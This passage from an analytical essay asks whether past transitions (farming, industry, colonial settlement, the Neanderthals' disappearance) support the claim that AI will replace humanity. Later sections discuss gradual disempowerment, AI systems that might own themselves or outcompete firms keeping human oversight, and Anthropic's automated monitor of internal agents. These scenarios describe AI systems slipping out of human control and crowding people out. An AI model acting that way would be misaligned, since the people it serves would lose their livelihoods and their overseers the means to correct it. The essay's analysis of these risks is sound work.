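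Absorption is the hardest to count because many indigenous people married settlers, and their descendants often stopped appearing in the records as indigenous. Some absorption was compulsory. A national inquiry in Australia concluded in 1997 that the authorities had taken between one in ten and one in three indigenous children from their families from 1910 to 1970. More descendants of absorbed people now appear in the records as indigenous. In the 2020 census, 9.7 million people in the United States described themselves as wholly or partly Native American, far more than births alone could explain. Many of them had indigenous ancestors whom earlier censuses had missed or classed as white.

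### How far industry was responsible

Much of this began before factories existed. The English settled in Virginia in 1607 and in Massachusetts in 1620 to farm. Many of the peoples they displaced along the Atlantic coast also farmed, growing maize, beans and squash. One farming population replaced another, much as the Bell Beaker people had replaced Britain's earlier farmers. A more productive social form was at most part of the reason.

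Industry mattered more in the nineteenth century. British and American mills needed cotton, and the American government expelled the Cherokee and their neighbours from land that included some of the best cotton country. Yorkshire's mills bought Australian wool, which gave settlers a reason to push sheep deep into Aboriginal land. Railways and steamships carried settlers into the interior, and mass-produced rifles made resistance much harder. Without industry, settlers would almost certainly have spread more slowly through western North America and inland Australia, and more of the inhabitants might have kept their land.

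Even then, the people who physically took the land were mostly farmers, herders and miners, while the industrial economy supplied the customers and the weapons. So these cases are evidence that a productive economy can help one people destroy another, but not that people who encounter an industrial economy can't make a living in it. South Korea's farmers also encountered an industrial economy that others had built. The difference was largely in who controlled the land, schools and government. Korea had also been a colony, under Japan until 1945, but most Koreans were still living in their own country when it industrialised.

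### Carvalho's comparison with AI

Carvalho thinks the best guide to the worst that AI could do is this colonial history, rather than earlier waves of automation. He focuses on the loss of culture and skills among the people who survived. Colonial governments confiscated land and children and suppressed religious rituals, hunting and fishing, and traditional forms of leadership. Young people grew up without adults who could teach them the old way of life. Addiction and other social problems followed, which made it harder to join the new economy as well.

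His comparison adds an outcome that the farming and industrial examples leave out. People can lose their social form without becoming carriers of the next one. Their descendants may survive, even in large numbers, but live at the edge of an economy that other people run, so counting survivors would not show the damage.

Carvalho thinks AI could do something similar by discouraging people from learning. His example is AlphaCode, a programming system from Google DeepMind. Its first version performed at the level of the median entrant in coding competitions, and its successor in 2023 beat 85% of entrants. A school pupil who reads this may decide that learning to code isn't worth the effort. If enough pupils decide the same, the next generation of programmers will be weaker, and the same system will beat 95% of them without having improved. Firms then have more reason to use the system, and the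 following generation has even less reason to study.

Carvalho describes three more ways the decline could reinforce itself. People who stop practising one skill may get worse at related ones, as a scientist who never did routine laboratory work might struggle to have new ideas later. People also learn from classmates and neighbours, so when some stop learning, others learn less. And where many adults are out of work, children see fewer examples of punctuality and persistence. In the cohort studies, educated children left farming for other work, whereas Carvalho fears that uneducated children will have no work to go to.

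The colonial parallel gives his mechanism only limited support. Indigenous peoples lost their skills and institutions after governments had taken their land and children by force, rather than by simply deciding that hunting was no longer worth learning. Their history shows that such a collapse can happen, but not that discouragement alone could cause one. Carvalho presents the scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad.

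He also mentions a milder case, the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government set out to modernise the country, conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat the best swordsmen in the world. The samurai lost their position and their traditions. But many could read and had connections, and a good number became officials, teachers, policemen or businessmen, options that most dispossessed Aboriginal families did not have.

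Carvalho does not assume that people would always survive, either. In his most extreme scenario, the owners of AI and robots no longer need workers, soldiers or taxpayers, and a small elite lives in isolated palaces after the rest of humanity has been eliminated. That would be population replacement, but the elite's descendants would replace the other humans, while AI systems did the work.

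## What is left of the argument once forms and people are separated

The first premise of the argument from past eras is that the dominant social form has always given way to a more productive one. This holds up fairly well for farming and industry, although the change was sometimes very slow. The second premise, that AI is the basis of the next form, is a forecast that archaeology can't confirm or refute. The third premise, that each new form displaced the people who had carried the old one, is true only in some senses of "displaced".

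| Meaning of "displaced" | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| The old form lost its dominance | True almost everywhere | True in every industrial country |
| Another population's descendants took most of the region | True in most of Europe, false in central Anatolia | True in much of North America and Australia, false in South Korea |
| Another species took the place of humans | False | False |

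The argument's conclusion, that the human species will be replaced, belongs in the bottom row, where the record contains no examples. Everyone who ploughed a field or ran a power loom was human. The third premise is therefore true of forms and of some populations but false of the species, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

In the middle row, a productive form has sometimes helped one population replace another, but both populations were human each time. Projected forward, this pattern suggests that people who control AI might replace people who don't, as in Carvalho's scenario of an elite in isolated palaces. That would be a catastrophe for most of humanity, but it is a different forecast from AI replacing people, because humans would still run the world.

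Populations have also replaced one another without any new form, as when the Bell Beaker people replaced Britain's earlier farmers. Similarly, one group of Neanderthal hunters seems to have replaced others. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) finds that the last Neanderthals across Europe largely descended from a population that began to diversify in south-western France about 65,000 years ago and later spread. So even where a new form did accompany population replacement, the form need not have been the main cause.

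### Concluding only that ways of life will change

The simplest way to repair the argument is to weaken its conclusion. If more productive forms tend to become dominant, and AI is the basis of the next such form, then present human ways of life will probably lose their dominance. This version doesn't need the third premise, because the first already covers what happens to forms.

Morris's example of the hunter-gatherer supports this conclusion well. He gave a smaller example on 80,000 Hours, saying that travel agents were very important to him in his twenties but that he would now have to go a long way to find one. He said new technology ended some occupations, while people in others now do their jobs much better. Presumably most of the travel agents found other work or retired.

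This conclusion is more troubling than it may sound. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi points out that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Given the choice, most people would probably not have chosen farming for humanity. Jared Diamond called it the worst mistake in the history of the human race, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Communities that farmed could hold more land, and their neighbours had to respond. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" when competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

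So people could live through the arrival of AI, adopt the new social form, and still be worse off. Someone who values an ordinary life of work, family and neighbourhood has reason to worry about that even if they don't expect AI to replace anybody. But the repaired argument doesn't establish what will happen to people, because its conclusion would be true whether office workers became gardeners or died out.

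### Those who adopt and those who don't

A more ambitious repair keeps the conclusion about humans but changes the premises:

1. When a more productive form arrives, those who don't take it up lose out to those who do.
2. AI is the basis of the next, more productive form.
3. Humans will not take it up.
4. So humans will lose out to those who do.

The new first premise fits the history much better than the old claim that the carriers of each form were displaced. Assadi describes how this could have worked for farming. Farmers got more food from a given area, so they could support larger populations. As numbers grew, the two sides fought over land, and the farmers tended to win. Foragers then had to "migrate, die, or adopt agriculture themselves". This would explain why foragers contributed most of the later ancestry in central Anatolia, where they took up farming, but little in much of Europe.

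There are exceptions, such as the Baltic foragers, who held out for a long time in a region where farming did poorly. The premise also doesn't cover what happens to people who do adopt the new way of life, and adopting it doesn't guarantee safety. The Cherokee took up much of the settlers' way of life and lost their land anyway.

The premise also need not always hold. Stone Age foragers could not have agreed across whole continents to keep farming out, but Assadi thinks that a world government, or close cooperation among states, could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage. If defence became much easier than attack, a community could also ignore what its competitors did. Many modern countries already restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi thinks these countries would be more competitive if they stopped doing so, yet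 their neighbours haven't replaced them.

He suspects that this freedom may not last. People now live far above subsistence, so they can keep habits that put them at a disadvantage, but population growth could eventually remove the surplus. Technology also now changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate disadvantageous customs before conditions change again. If technical progress slowed, it would have more time. The first premise is therefore best read as describing a tendency that was strong in prehistory and is weaker now, and that people may or may not be able to resist in future.

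The shifts to farming and industry don't support the premise that humans will not take up the new form, because humans took it up both times. They aren't much evidence against the premise either, since no plough or steam engine could have taken up the new form instead. The case for the premise has to come from claims about AI. Assadi defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or more effectively than humans can. If companies build AGI, employers will have little reason to hire people, and whether people could carry the new form in some other way becomes a serious question.

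But showing that humans will be shut out of production would make most of the case that AI will replace them, without any mention of foragers. The historical examples would add only evidence that people outside the dominant social form have often fared badly.

Without that premise, the repaired argument is about relations among humans. People, firms and countries that refuse AI may lose out to those that use it. Hanson similarly expects those who embrace the next era's methods to marginalise those who resist. A government deciding whether to keep AI out of its economy should take the warning seriously, but it is not a warning that AI will replace humanity.

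### The Neanderthals

A defender's best reply is that the relevant transitions are those in human evolution, rather than farming and industry. Hanson's list of great changes begins with the arrival of humans about two million years ago, and he notes that all but one kind of human eventually went extinct. Morris compares people today with Neanderthals. He told Wiblin that more intelligent, bigger-brained species repeatedly replaced one another in human evolution, and that Neanderthals probably couldn't conceive of the threat that modern humans posed to them.

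The shift from Neanderthals to modern humans was a change of carriers, because a Neanderthal could not become a modern human the way a forager could become a farmer. The two lineages had separated around 500,000 years ago, and Neanderthals disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe.

Neanderthals left some descendants. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event*, people outside Africa today have 1 to 2% Neanderthal DNA. The study it describes compared 300 genomes and dated the mixing to about 47,000 years ago. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024) reports 2.9% Neanderthal DNA for two early Europeans, one from Ranis in Germany and one from Zlatý kůň in the Czech Republic.

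One per cent Neanderthal ancestry in more than six billion people adds up to the full ancestry of over 60 million. By one estimate, the Neanderthal population may have been between 5,000 and 70,000, so there is far more Neanderthal DNA in the world now than when Neanderthals were alive, even though there are no Neanderthals left. As in the valley, a population can be almost completely replaced and still have living descendants.

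### Extinction or absorption

Some researchers think "extinction" is the wrong word for what happened to the Neanderthals. Live Science's *Neanderthals didn't truly go extinct* reports a study estimating that Neanderthals got between 2.5 and 3.7% of their DNA from modern humans. So people had moved between the two populations and had children there long before the Neanderthals disappeared. If mixing went far enough, modern humans could have absorbed the Neanderthals by interbreeding instead of driving them out.

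Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, worked out how long this would take. In their model, small numbers of modern humans join Neanderthal groups at regular intervals, and neither species has any advantage in surviving or having children. Each person carries two copies of a gene, and at the start every copy is Neanderthal. If newcomers make up a share χ of the group each time, the Neanderthal share of the copies after J rounds is (1 − χ)^J. The share of people with two modern human copies is then

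(1 − (1 − χ)^J)²

If newcomers make up 2% of a group in each round of immigration, it takes about 262 rounds, or some 26,000 years at one round per century, before 99% of people have two modern copies of a given gene. Amadei and colleagues conclude that immigration of between 0.8 and 8% per round could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years. This would not have required war, an epidemic or superior intelligence.

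In Europe there may have been little time for this, because some estimates have the two species overlapping there for only 5,000 to 6,000 years. For the process to finish in 6,000 years, newcomers would have to make up more than 8% of each group every century. The model also treats the supply of modern humans as unlimited. This is reasonable if they greatly outnumbered Neanderthals, but it means the model assumes a large modern human population without explaining why there was one.

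The DNA of the last Neanderthals is a bigger problem. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) recovered DNA from Neanderthals at sites in Belgium and France and looked for long stretches inherited from modern humans. DNA is shuffled in each generation, which breaks these stretches into shorter pieces, so long ones are a sign of recent mixing. These Neanderthals lived at most 500 generations after the two species could first have met in this period. If modern human DNA had entered their population in that time, some should have had several stretches longer than one centimorgan, a length with about a 1% chance of breaking in each generation. The longest candidate was 0.41 centimorgans, and it was more likely a trace of much older contact.

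Geneticists now have this kind of data for 16 Neanderthals from the last 10,000 years or so of the species, and none has recent modern human ancestry. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia with genomes more than 40,000 years old have Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back.

A sample of 16 individuals is too small to rule out a modest amount of mixing. If one late Neanderthal in ten had recent modern human ancestry, a random sample of 16 would miss it 19% of the time. If one in five had it, the chance falls to about 3%. The sample isn't random either, since many of the remains come from a few Belgian caves. But the model predicts that most of the population had converted genetically by this time, which is very hard to reconcile with finding no recent modern human ancestry in any of the 16.

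Amadei and colleagues knew of a similar difficulty, which is that a late Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia has less modern human ancestry than one who lived some 80,000 years earlier in Siberia. They suggest that people from this date whom we can still recognise as Neanderthals came from isolated groups that had not mixed with modern humans. That may be right for a few of them, but a population halfway through absorption should contain many people with large shares of both ancestries, and none of the 16 Neanderthals or 13 modern humans seems to have such a mix.

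Bossoms Mesa and colleagues offer several explanations for the one-sided pattern. Mixing may have involved only a few local groups of Neanderthals but happened early enough in the modern human expansion that all later modern humans outside Africa inherited Neanderthal DNA. Or the children of mixed couples may usually have grown up among modern humans. In that case, some Neanderthals joined the modern human population, much as women from farming villages joined foragers in the Low Countries, but those who stayed behind died out.

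On present evidence, absorption accounts for a small part of what happened and replacement for most of it. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that other causes probably contributed. Even if absorption had been complete, it would offer little reassurance about AI, because people and computer programs can't have children together.

### Whether intelligence decided it

Morris's comparison also assumes that the more intelligent species won because it was more intelligent. In *Neandertal Demise*, Villa and Roebroeks (2014) reviewed the archaeological evidence and found that the remains of Neanderthals and modern humans did not differ enough to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance by inferiority. They limited this conclusion to abilities that leave archaeological traces, and a difference in language or planning might leave none. Other researchers still argue that modern humans hunted better,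 ate a wider range of foods or had larger social networks.

Neanderthals may have died out for other reasons. Their groups were small and scattered, and a run of bad luck with births or deaths could have wiped out many of them. The climate was also unstable. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared harmful mutations in earlier and later Neanderthals to test for genetic deterioration, and found no significant increase. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) notes that nobody has substantiated claims of direct fighting between the species. But the mere presence of modern humans could have kept Neanderthals out of the best places to live.

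So the case shows that one kind of human can disappear after another arrives. It is weaker evidence that intelligence determines the outcome. Sutton's argument for succession relies on that claim without supporting it.

### Counting the cases

Neanderthals and modern humans both lived by foraging, so the Neanderthals' disappearance, about 30,000 years before anyone farmed, was a change of species without a change of social form. Hanson's list begins nearly two million years earlier with the first humans, whose arrival brought a new way of life as well as a new kind of being.

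| Event | New social form? | New species? |
|---|---|---|
| First humans, about 2 million years ago | Yes | Yes |
| Disappearance of Neanderthals, about 40,000 years ago | No | Yes |
| Spread of farming | Yes | No |
| Spread of industry | Yes | No |

Hanson's series leaves out the second row. It groups one change of species with two changes of form and calls all three "transitions." The term suits the jumps in growth rate he was studying, but those jumps don't show whether the next one will bring a new species.

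The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula for guessing from a short run of cases. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula is called the rule of succession, a name unrelated to AI succession. For farming and industry alone, two transitions with no change of species, it gives a 25% chance that the next transition will bring one. Adding the arrival of humans raises this to 40%. There is so little data that a single case from two million years ago moves the estimate by 15 percentage points. The formula also assumes that the trials are alike, as when someone draws balls from the same urn, and that assumption is in dispute. If there is a trend in so short a series, it is away from changes of species, since the only one came first.

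A defender can make a stronger argument by replacing the eras with the history of human species. Several human species once lived at the same time, and only one is left. If AI is like a new species, this history is the relevant precedent, and it is alarming. The argument then survives, but the shifts to farming and industry that it started from become irrelevant.

The argument now depends on whether AI is more like a rival species or a tool such as the plough. Wiblin thinks this is the biggest difference between him and people who are relaxed about AI. They think of it as a new consumer product, while he thinks of it as systems that will be able to copy themselves with changes, so that the ones that copy themselves best will spread. If he's right, evolution is a sensible guide to whether AI will replace people.

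The resemblance would still be partial. Neanderthals didn't design modern humans and had no control over what modern humans wanted. The two species also needed much the same things. Biologists since Georgii Gause, who studied competition between species in the 1930s, have argued that two species with the same needs can't coexist indefinitely in a uniform environment. AI systems don't eat, and Morris doubts that they would want land. He thinks they would be more likely to compete with people for energy, but expects a superintelligence to find new sources of it. That hope depends on the abilities and aims of future machines, which can't be learned from fossils.

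### "Humans have always come through"

Humanity survived farming and industry, and people also make the opposite mistake of concluding from this that it will survive AI. The question is how much past survival should change anyone's estimate of the danger.

Probability theory has a simple way to answer this. Start with the odds that AI will replace humans, as they seemed before considering the record, and multiply them by a likelihood ratio:

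new odds = old odds × P(past survival, if AI will replace us) / P(past survival, if it won't)

If humanity's past survival was much less likely in a world where AI later replaces humans than in one where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is well below 1, and the record is reassuring. If survival was equally likely in both, the ratio is 1, and the record doesn't change the odds of replacement.

No earlier technique could run without people. An ox needed somebody to drive it and a loom needed somebody to mend the threads, so the spread of farming or industry could hardly have eliminated humans as a species. People were almost certain to survive those changes whether or not AI later replaces them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Somebody who thought there was a 20% chance of replacement should still think so after reading about the Industrial Revolution.

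The ratio needn't be exactly 1. Perhaps humans survived past changes partly because they are adaptable, or good at controlling dangerous inventions, and the same qualities would help with AI. Suppose past survival had a probability of 99% if AI will not replace us and 95% if it will. The ratio is then 0.96, and the estimate falls from 20% to about 19.3%. A large reduction would require believing that farming or industry came close to wiping out the species, and that the qualities that saved it will also protect it from AI.

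Horses had a similar record. Morris described a paper by his Stanford colleague Matt Lowenstein, which compares humans' relations with AI to horses' relations with humans. People domesticated horses about 5,000 years ago and gradually found more uses for them, including carts, chariots, riding and ploughing. The number of horses grew to many millions by the nineteenth century. Then the internal combustion engine took over their work, and their numbers fell by more than 90% in the twentieth century. Anyone who looked at the figures in 1900 would have seen 5,000 years of success. But horses would have flourished during that time whether or not tractors were about to be invented, because no earlier machine, not even the steam engine, had replaced them for most work on farms and roads.

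Morris tells a related story about a turkey that eats its corn safely every day for most of a year and concludes, just before Thanksgiving, that it is safe. He uses the story to recommend relying on long-run trends rather than assuming that tomorrow will be like today. But a trend is also a summary of past days, and a turkey that projected its own weight gain forward would have been wrong too. The story is as much a problem for people who expect AI to take over because of past eras as for people who expect humans to survive because of them.

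### How victors treat the people they outcompete

The historical record contains much more than the fact of survival, including how farmers and settlers treated the people they outcompeted. That treatment may be evidence about how powerful agents behave in general. If so, the likelihood ratio for these details could be quite different from 1, even though the ratio for survival is close to 1.

Morris gave Wiblin evidence on both sides. Competition between species is usually brutal, he said, and largely explains why 99% of the species that have ever existed are extinct. But human victors, unlike other animals, can bring the losers into their own community. Rulers who had won power by force then wanted their subjects to plough and pay taxes instead of killing one another. By his estimate, the chance of a violent death fell from about one in ten during the ice age to about one in a hundred in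 the twentieth century. He is optimistic that machines will see little to gain from violence.

Wiblin was less sure. He replied that the United States is fairly peaceful now, but only after settlers took nearly all the land from its earlier inhabitants. A civilisation of machines could be just as peaceful after it had pushed humans aside. The Neanderthals disappeared, and there is no good evidence of a war. Machines might avoid violence and still leave people with nowhere to live.

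It's hard to say how far the historical cases apply to AI, because the victors were human and had human motives. Morris points out that most human violence is over reputation and sexual rivalry rather than resources, and an AI may have neither motive. The behaviour of past conquerors is some evidence, but it should probably raise or lower an estimate of the chance that AI will replace people only a little.

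The most useful part may be the reason victors spared people. Morris's rulers protected peasants because they lived off the peasants' work. Wiblin observed that where wealth comes mainly from natural resources, as in Saudi Arabia or Russia, a ruler with an army to hold the oil fields has less need to keep the population productive or content. He expects that people will eventually stop being useful for production, and asked why machines would then keep trading with them. In much of North America and Australia, settlers wanted the land more than the inhabitants' labour, and those inhabitants were among the people who fared worst.

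## Whether people can adopt a way of life built on AI

In the past, adopting a new way of life protected people when existing people or their children could learn it, the gains reached those who learned it, and it needed people to run it. In central Anatolia, the locals who learned to grow wheat ate what they grew, and there was nobody else to sow the next crop. South Korea's farm children went to school and earned wages in shipyards that needed their labor. The Cherokee also learned the settlers' way of life and were able to run it, but the gains went to the people who took their land.

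The need for people helps to explain why they received any of the gains, as when rulers protected peasants in Morris's account. But being needed does not guarantee people a share. Slave owners also needed labour, and they kept nearly everything it produced, though they had to keep the labourers alive.

Farming and industry always needed people. A way of life built on AI may or may not need them, depending on how they would take part. The table gives a rough assessment of four possibilities.

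| Way of taking part | Can existing people join? | Do the gains reach them? | Does the form need them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI tools | Yes, and many already have | While their part of the work is scarce | For now |
| Merging with AI | Unknown, as the technology is crude | Unclear | Probably not, if machines work better alone |
| Becoming an emulation | Only if a copy is the same person | They reach the copies | Until some other AI works better |
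| Owning a firm that AI agents run | Only with money to invest | While courts enforce the owners' claims | Only as owners |

### People who use AI tools

An accountant who has an AI system prepare the accounts and then checks them is much like a forager with her first sickle. Each has changed how she works but is still the same person. Learning to use AI doesn't seem to be a great obstacle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, analysed about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, a tool for directing an AI agent through programming work. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. These users chose the tool and kept using it, so the figure doesn't show how many others tried it and gave up.

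It is harder to say whether the gains will last. As long as AI does only part of a job, the person who does the rest can become more valuable. This follows from what programmers call Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole job can be done. Suppose an accountant spends a tenth of her time on a set of accounts checking it, and AI makes everything else instantaneous. She can then finish ten times as many sets of accounts by spending all her time checking. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

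If AI learns to do the checking too, the firm no longer has a reason to pay her. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple model in which AI takes over every task within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. Good pay among people who use AI today is therefore weak evidence about how they will fare later, because they would be paid well early on whether or not a collapse was coming.

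### How much of the work AI does so far

Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of American firms said they used AI, and 20% to 23% expected to within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Such expectations have been reliable before. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI by the middle of the year, and a Federal Reserve (2026) note reports that the result was in line with this. However, the jump from 9% to 18% is partly due to a change in the survey question. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function, which covers more uses.

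The share also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but these firms had 32% of the employees because large firms use it more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them may use it without their managers knowing. Most firms haven't reorganised around AI. Among those that had adopted it, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

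The survey of individuals is better evidence of who carries the new form, because a firm counts as an adopter in the Census figures whether it trains its clerks to use AI or replaces them with it.

The best-known evidence on the other side is an index Anthropic published in September 2026 of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, more than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. So people still closely directed at least 64% of the work.

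The method deserves some suspicion because Anthropic sells Claude and used Claude to rate Claude's own contribution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then examined how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model gave the ratings. If that model overrated Claude's contribution equally in both months, the rise would still be real, but the level might be too high.

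Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models, but the figures don't measure speed. A company could let AI lead a quarter of its work and move no faster than before if supervisors spent the time they saved on correcting mistakes.

The word "supervises" may also suggest that people watch the agents more than they do. Raj reports that around 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions agents made, or over 21,000. The system also flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further review and passes about 50 of them to people. Staff who set the agents' tasks presumably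 look at the results as well, but machines do most of the safety checking.

The survey and the index are compatible, because many people can take up AI while the amount of work that needs people shrinks. Anthropic is an extreme case, since its staff know the tools better than almost anyone and programming is what the tools do best. A hospital or a building site could take far longer to reach the same point, or never do so.

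### Merging with machines

If working beside AI is no longer worthwhile, people might try to combine with it. Morris took this idea seriously when he wrote *Why the West Rules—For Now*, and imagined people's brains networked with a giant computer. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers have sent signals between brains over the internet, but that these experiments were very limited and crude. The futurist Ray Kurzweil hoped to go further by scanning human brains and merging them with one another and with machines.

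Morris has since become doubtful. He dislikes the word "artificial", because a conscious machine would not think of itself that way. It would be a different intelligence with its own purposes, and it "may or may not want to share its being with us". Its main goal is unlikely to be keeping Kurzweil alive for ever. Morris, who keeps horses, thinks people may understand such a mind about as well as his horses understand him.

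Wiblin's doubt would apply even to a machine with no wishes. He expects a machine intelligence trained in its own way to be far better than a human-machine hybrid, because engineters can keep improving chips and algorithms while the human brain stays as it is. He compares the hybrid to an aircraft made by joining birds to a machine, which someone in the nineteenth century might have expected. The nearest thing we have is a plane with a bird on board. The bird adds nothing to the flight, and designing the plane around it would have made the plane worse. Morris agreed that nobody can scale up a sparrow into a 747. Wiblin concludes that hybrids could become the main kind of thinker on Earth only if the whole world suppressed machines that had not merged with people.

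The analogy is good evidence that merging with machines wouldn't keep people needed. It is weaker evidence that merged people couldn't live well, since the bird in the plane does reach its destination. A person with a machine memory might enjoy a long and interesting life while contributing nothing that a machine couldn't do alone, but somebody would have to keep supporting her.

### Emulated people

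Hanson's ems avoid the problem with the bird, because the whole person becomes software. In Info-Tech's interview *Robin Hanson*, he gives the scenario of *The Age of Em* at least a 1% chance and says he now fears it will take longer than he had hoped. He advises people from the old world to "switch over" and join the new one as best they can.

A forager could follow that advice by planting crops. Suppose a woman of fifty follows it by having her brain scanned, and the scan does her no harm. The scan produces an em, a software copy of her mind that remembers walking into the clinic, and the woman herself goes home that afternoon. The em can work in the new economy, but the woman has not converted to it. She has the same body and skills as she had that morning, and she now has a competitor with the same skills that runs a thousand times faster.

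If the scan destroyed her brain, nobody would take the bus home, but the em would be the same. It seems odd that the woman's death should determine whether she has been copied or converted into an em. Some philosophers would answer that the em continues her memories and character, and that survival requires nothing more. On their view, being human was only a phase for her, as foraging was for the first farmers. But if the scan leaves her brain intact, their view implies that she also continues as the woman on the bus, who is still outside the em economy.

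Even a perfect copy of a person would need a job, and if most ems are copies of about a thousand people, as Hanson expects, most scans will have few buyers. He also told Info-Tech that emulation is not obviously the first human-level AI to arrive. He chose it for a book because people know a lot about human brains, which makes a world of ems easier to predict than one with some unknown AI. That is a sensible reason to write about ems, but it doesn't make them more likely. If another kind of AI arrives first and costs less to use, ems will be in the same position as Wiblin's hybrids.

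### Firms run by AI for human owners

People can own a business without learning a new skill or changing their brains. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, with people still setting the direction. At the lower ratio, the economy would have to produce 100 times as much to keep everybody employed. But a retired nurse whose pension fund held shares in such companies could live on the dividends without knowing what the companies did.

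Hanson expects something close to this for most humans, and it is probably the easiest route for people who already have savings. A family that has only its wages would have to acquire shares before those wages fell, or depend on a government to give it shares.

Shares are also easier to lose than skills. A woman who had learned to grow barley could start again in the next valley if somebody drove her out. A share is a claim on a company, and it is worth something only while courts and police uphold it. The Cherokee lost their farms and mills when the American government would not uphold their ownership.

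The owners might not be in charge, either. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large-scale and complex for people to oversee closely, and they mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

### One AI-run firm among a thousand

Whether it matters that AI-run firms outgrow the others depends on what the others lose. Imagine 1,000 equal firms run by people. They all adopt AI tools, and each grows by 5% a year. One more firm of the same size is run entirely by AI agents and grows by 30% a year. It matches the combined output of the thousand when

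1.30^t = 1,000 × 1.05^t

which gives t = ln(1,000) / ln(1.30/1.05), or about 32 years. By then the human-run firms produce about 4.8 times as much as they did at the start. Ten years later their share of output is down to 11%, and they produce nearly eight times as much as at the start. Dominance in output has passed to the AI-run firm, yet no human-run firm has closed and, unless the population has grown very fast, people are richer than before. They are in the position of the 900 foragers in the valley whose neighbours multiplied.

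Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome *relative disempowerment*. People keep or even increase their wealth but lose their influence over the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs although the economy as a whole is rich. One cause they suggest is competition for scarce resources such as land, energy and raw materials.

Adding electricity to the example shows how the first outcome can lead to the second. Suppose the supply of electricity grows by 2.2% a year and every firm gets a share equal to its share of output. The amount that reaches the human-run firms is then

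human share of output × total supply

This amount rises for about 22 years, to some 45% above its starting level. It then begins to fall, although the AI-run firm still has only a tenth of total output. By year 32 the human-run firms are back to roughly their starting amount, and by year 42 they have about a quarter of it. They would probably have stopped growing at 5% a year long before then, so the real decline would be faster.

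So absolute loss can begin well before AI becomes dominant. It need not happen if supply grows fast enough, but in this example the electricity supply would have to grow by nearly 24% a year for the human-run firms never to lose any. The AI-run firm might achieve that for a while by building power stations, but it could not expand farmland at that rate.

The relative decline could also become an absolute loss if the AI-run firm took the human-run firms' customers. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that markets will stop producing costly goods for people whose share of the money is shrinking, or will let the infrastructure those people depend on decay. Entertainment might stay cheap while food and housing become unaffordable. And if people live on dividends or public payments, they can lose their income as soon as the institutions that provide it stop paying.

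### When firms and states stop needing people

In Anatolia, the way of life changed but the people mostly stayed. Kulveit and colleagues describe the reverse, in which companies still buy and sell, courts still sit, and governments still hold elections and collect taxes, but AI systems do more and more of the work that people used to do there.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because the institutions can't run without people. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of it, so American firms mostly sell to people whom other firms pay. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers gave even autocratic governments a reason to build schools, which Kulveit and colleagues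 think helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Like Wiblin, they also cite oil states, which tend to be less accountable to citizens they don't need.

AI could weaken this dependence in steps:

1. Firms that let AI make decisions outcompete firms that insist on human oversight, and states face the same pressure from rival states.
2. As AI does more of the work, wages and the taxes on them make up less of the economy.
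3. Firms and governments then have less reason to keep people educated, content or represented.
4. People also have less power to object. A strike by workers whom nobody needs costs the employer nothing, and automated police can't refuse an order as human police can.

This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its user wants. Trying to fix one part of the problem can also make another worse. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can still buy food, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them.

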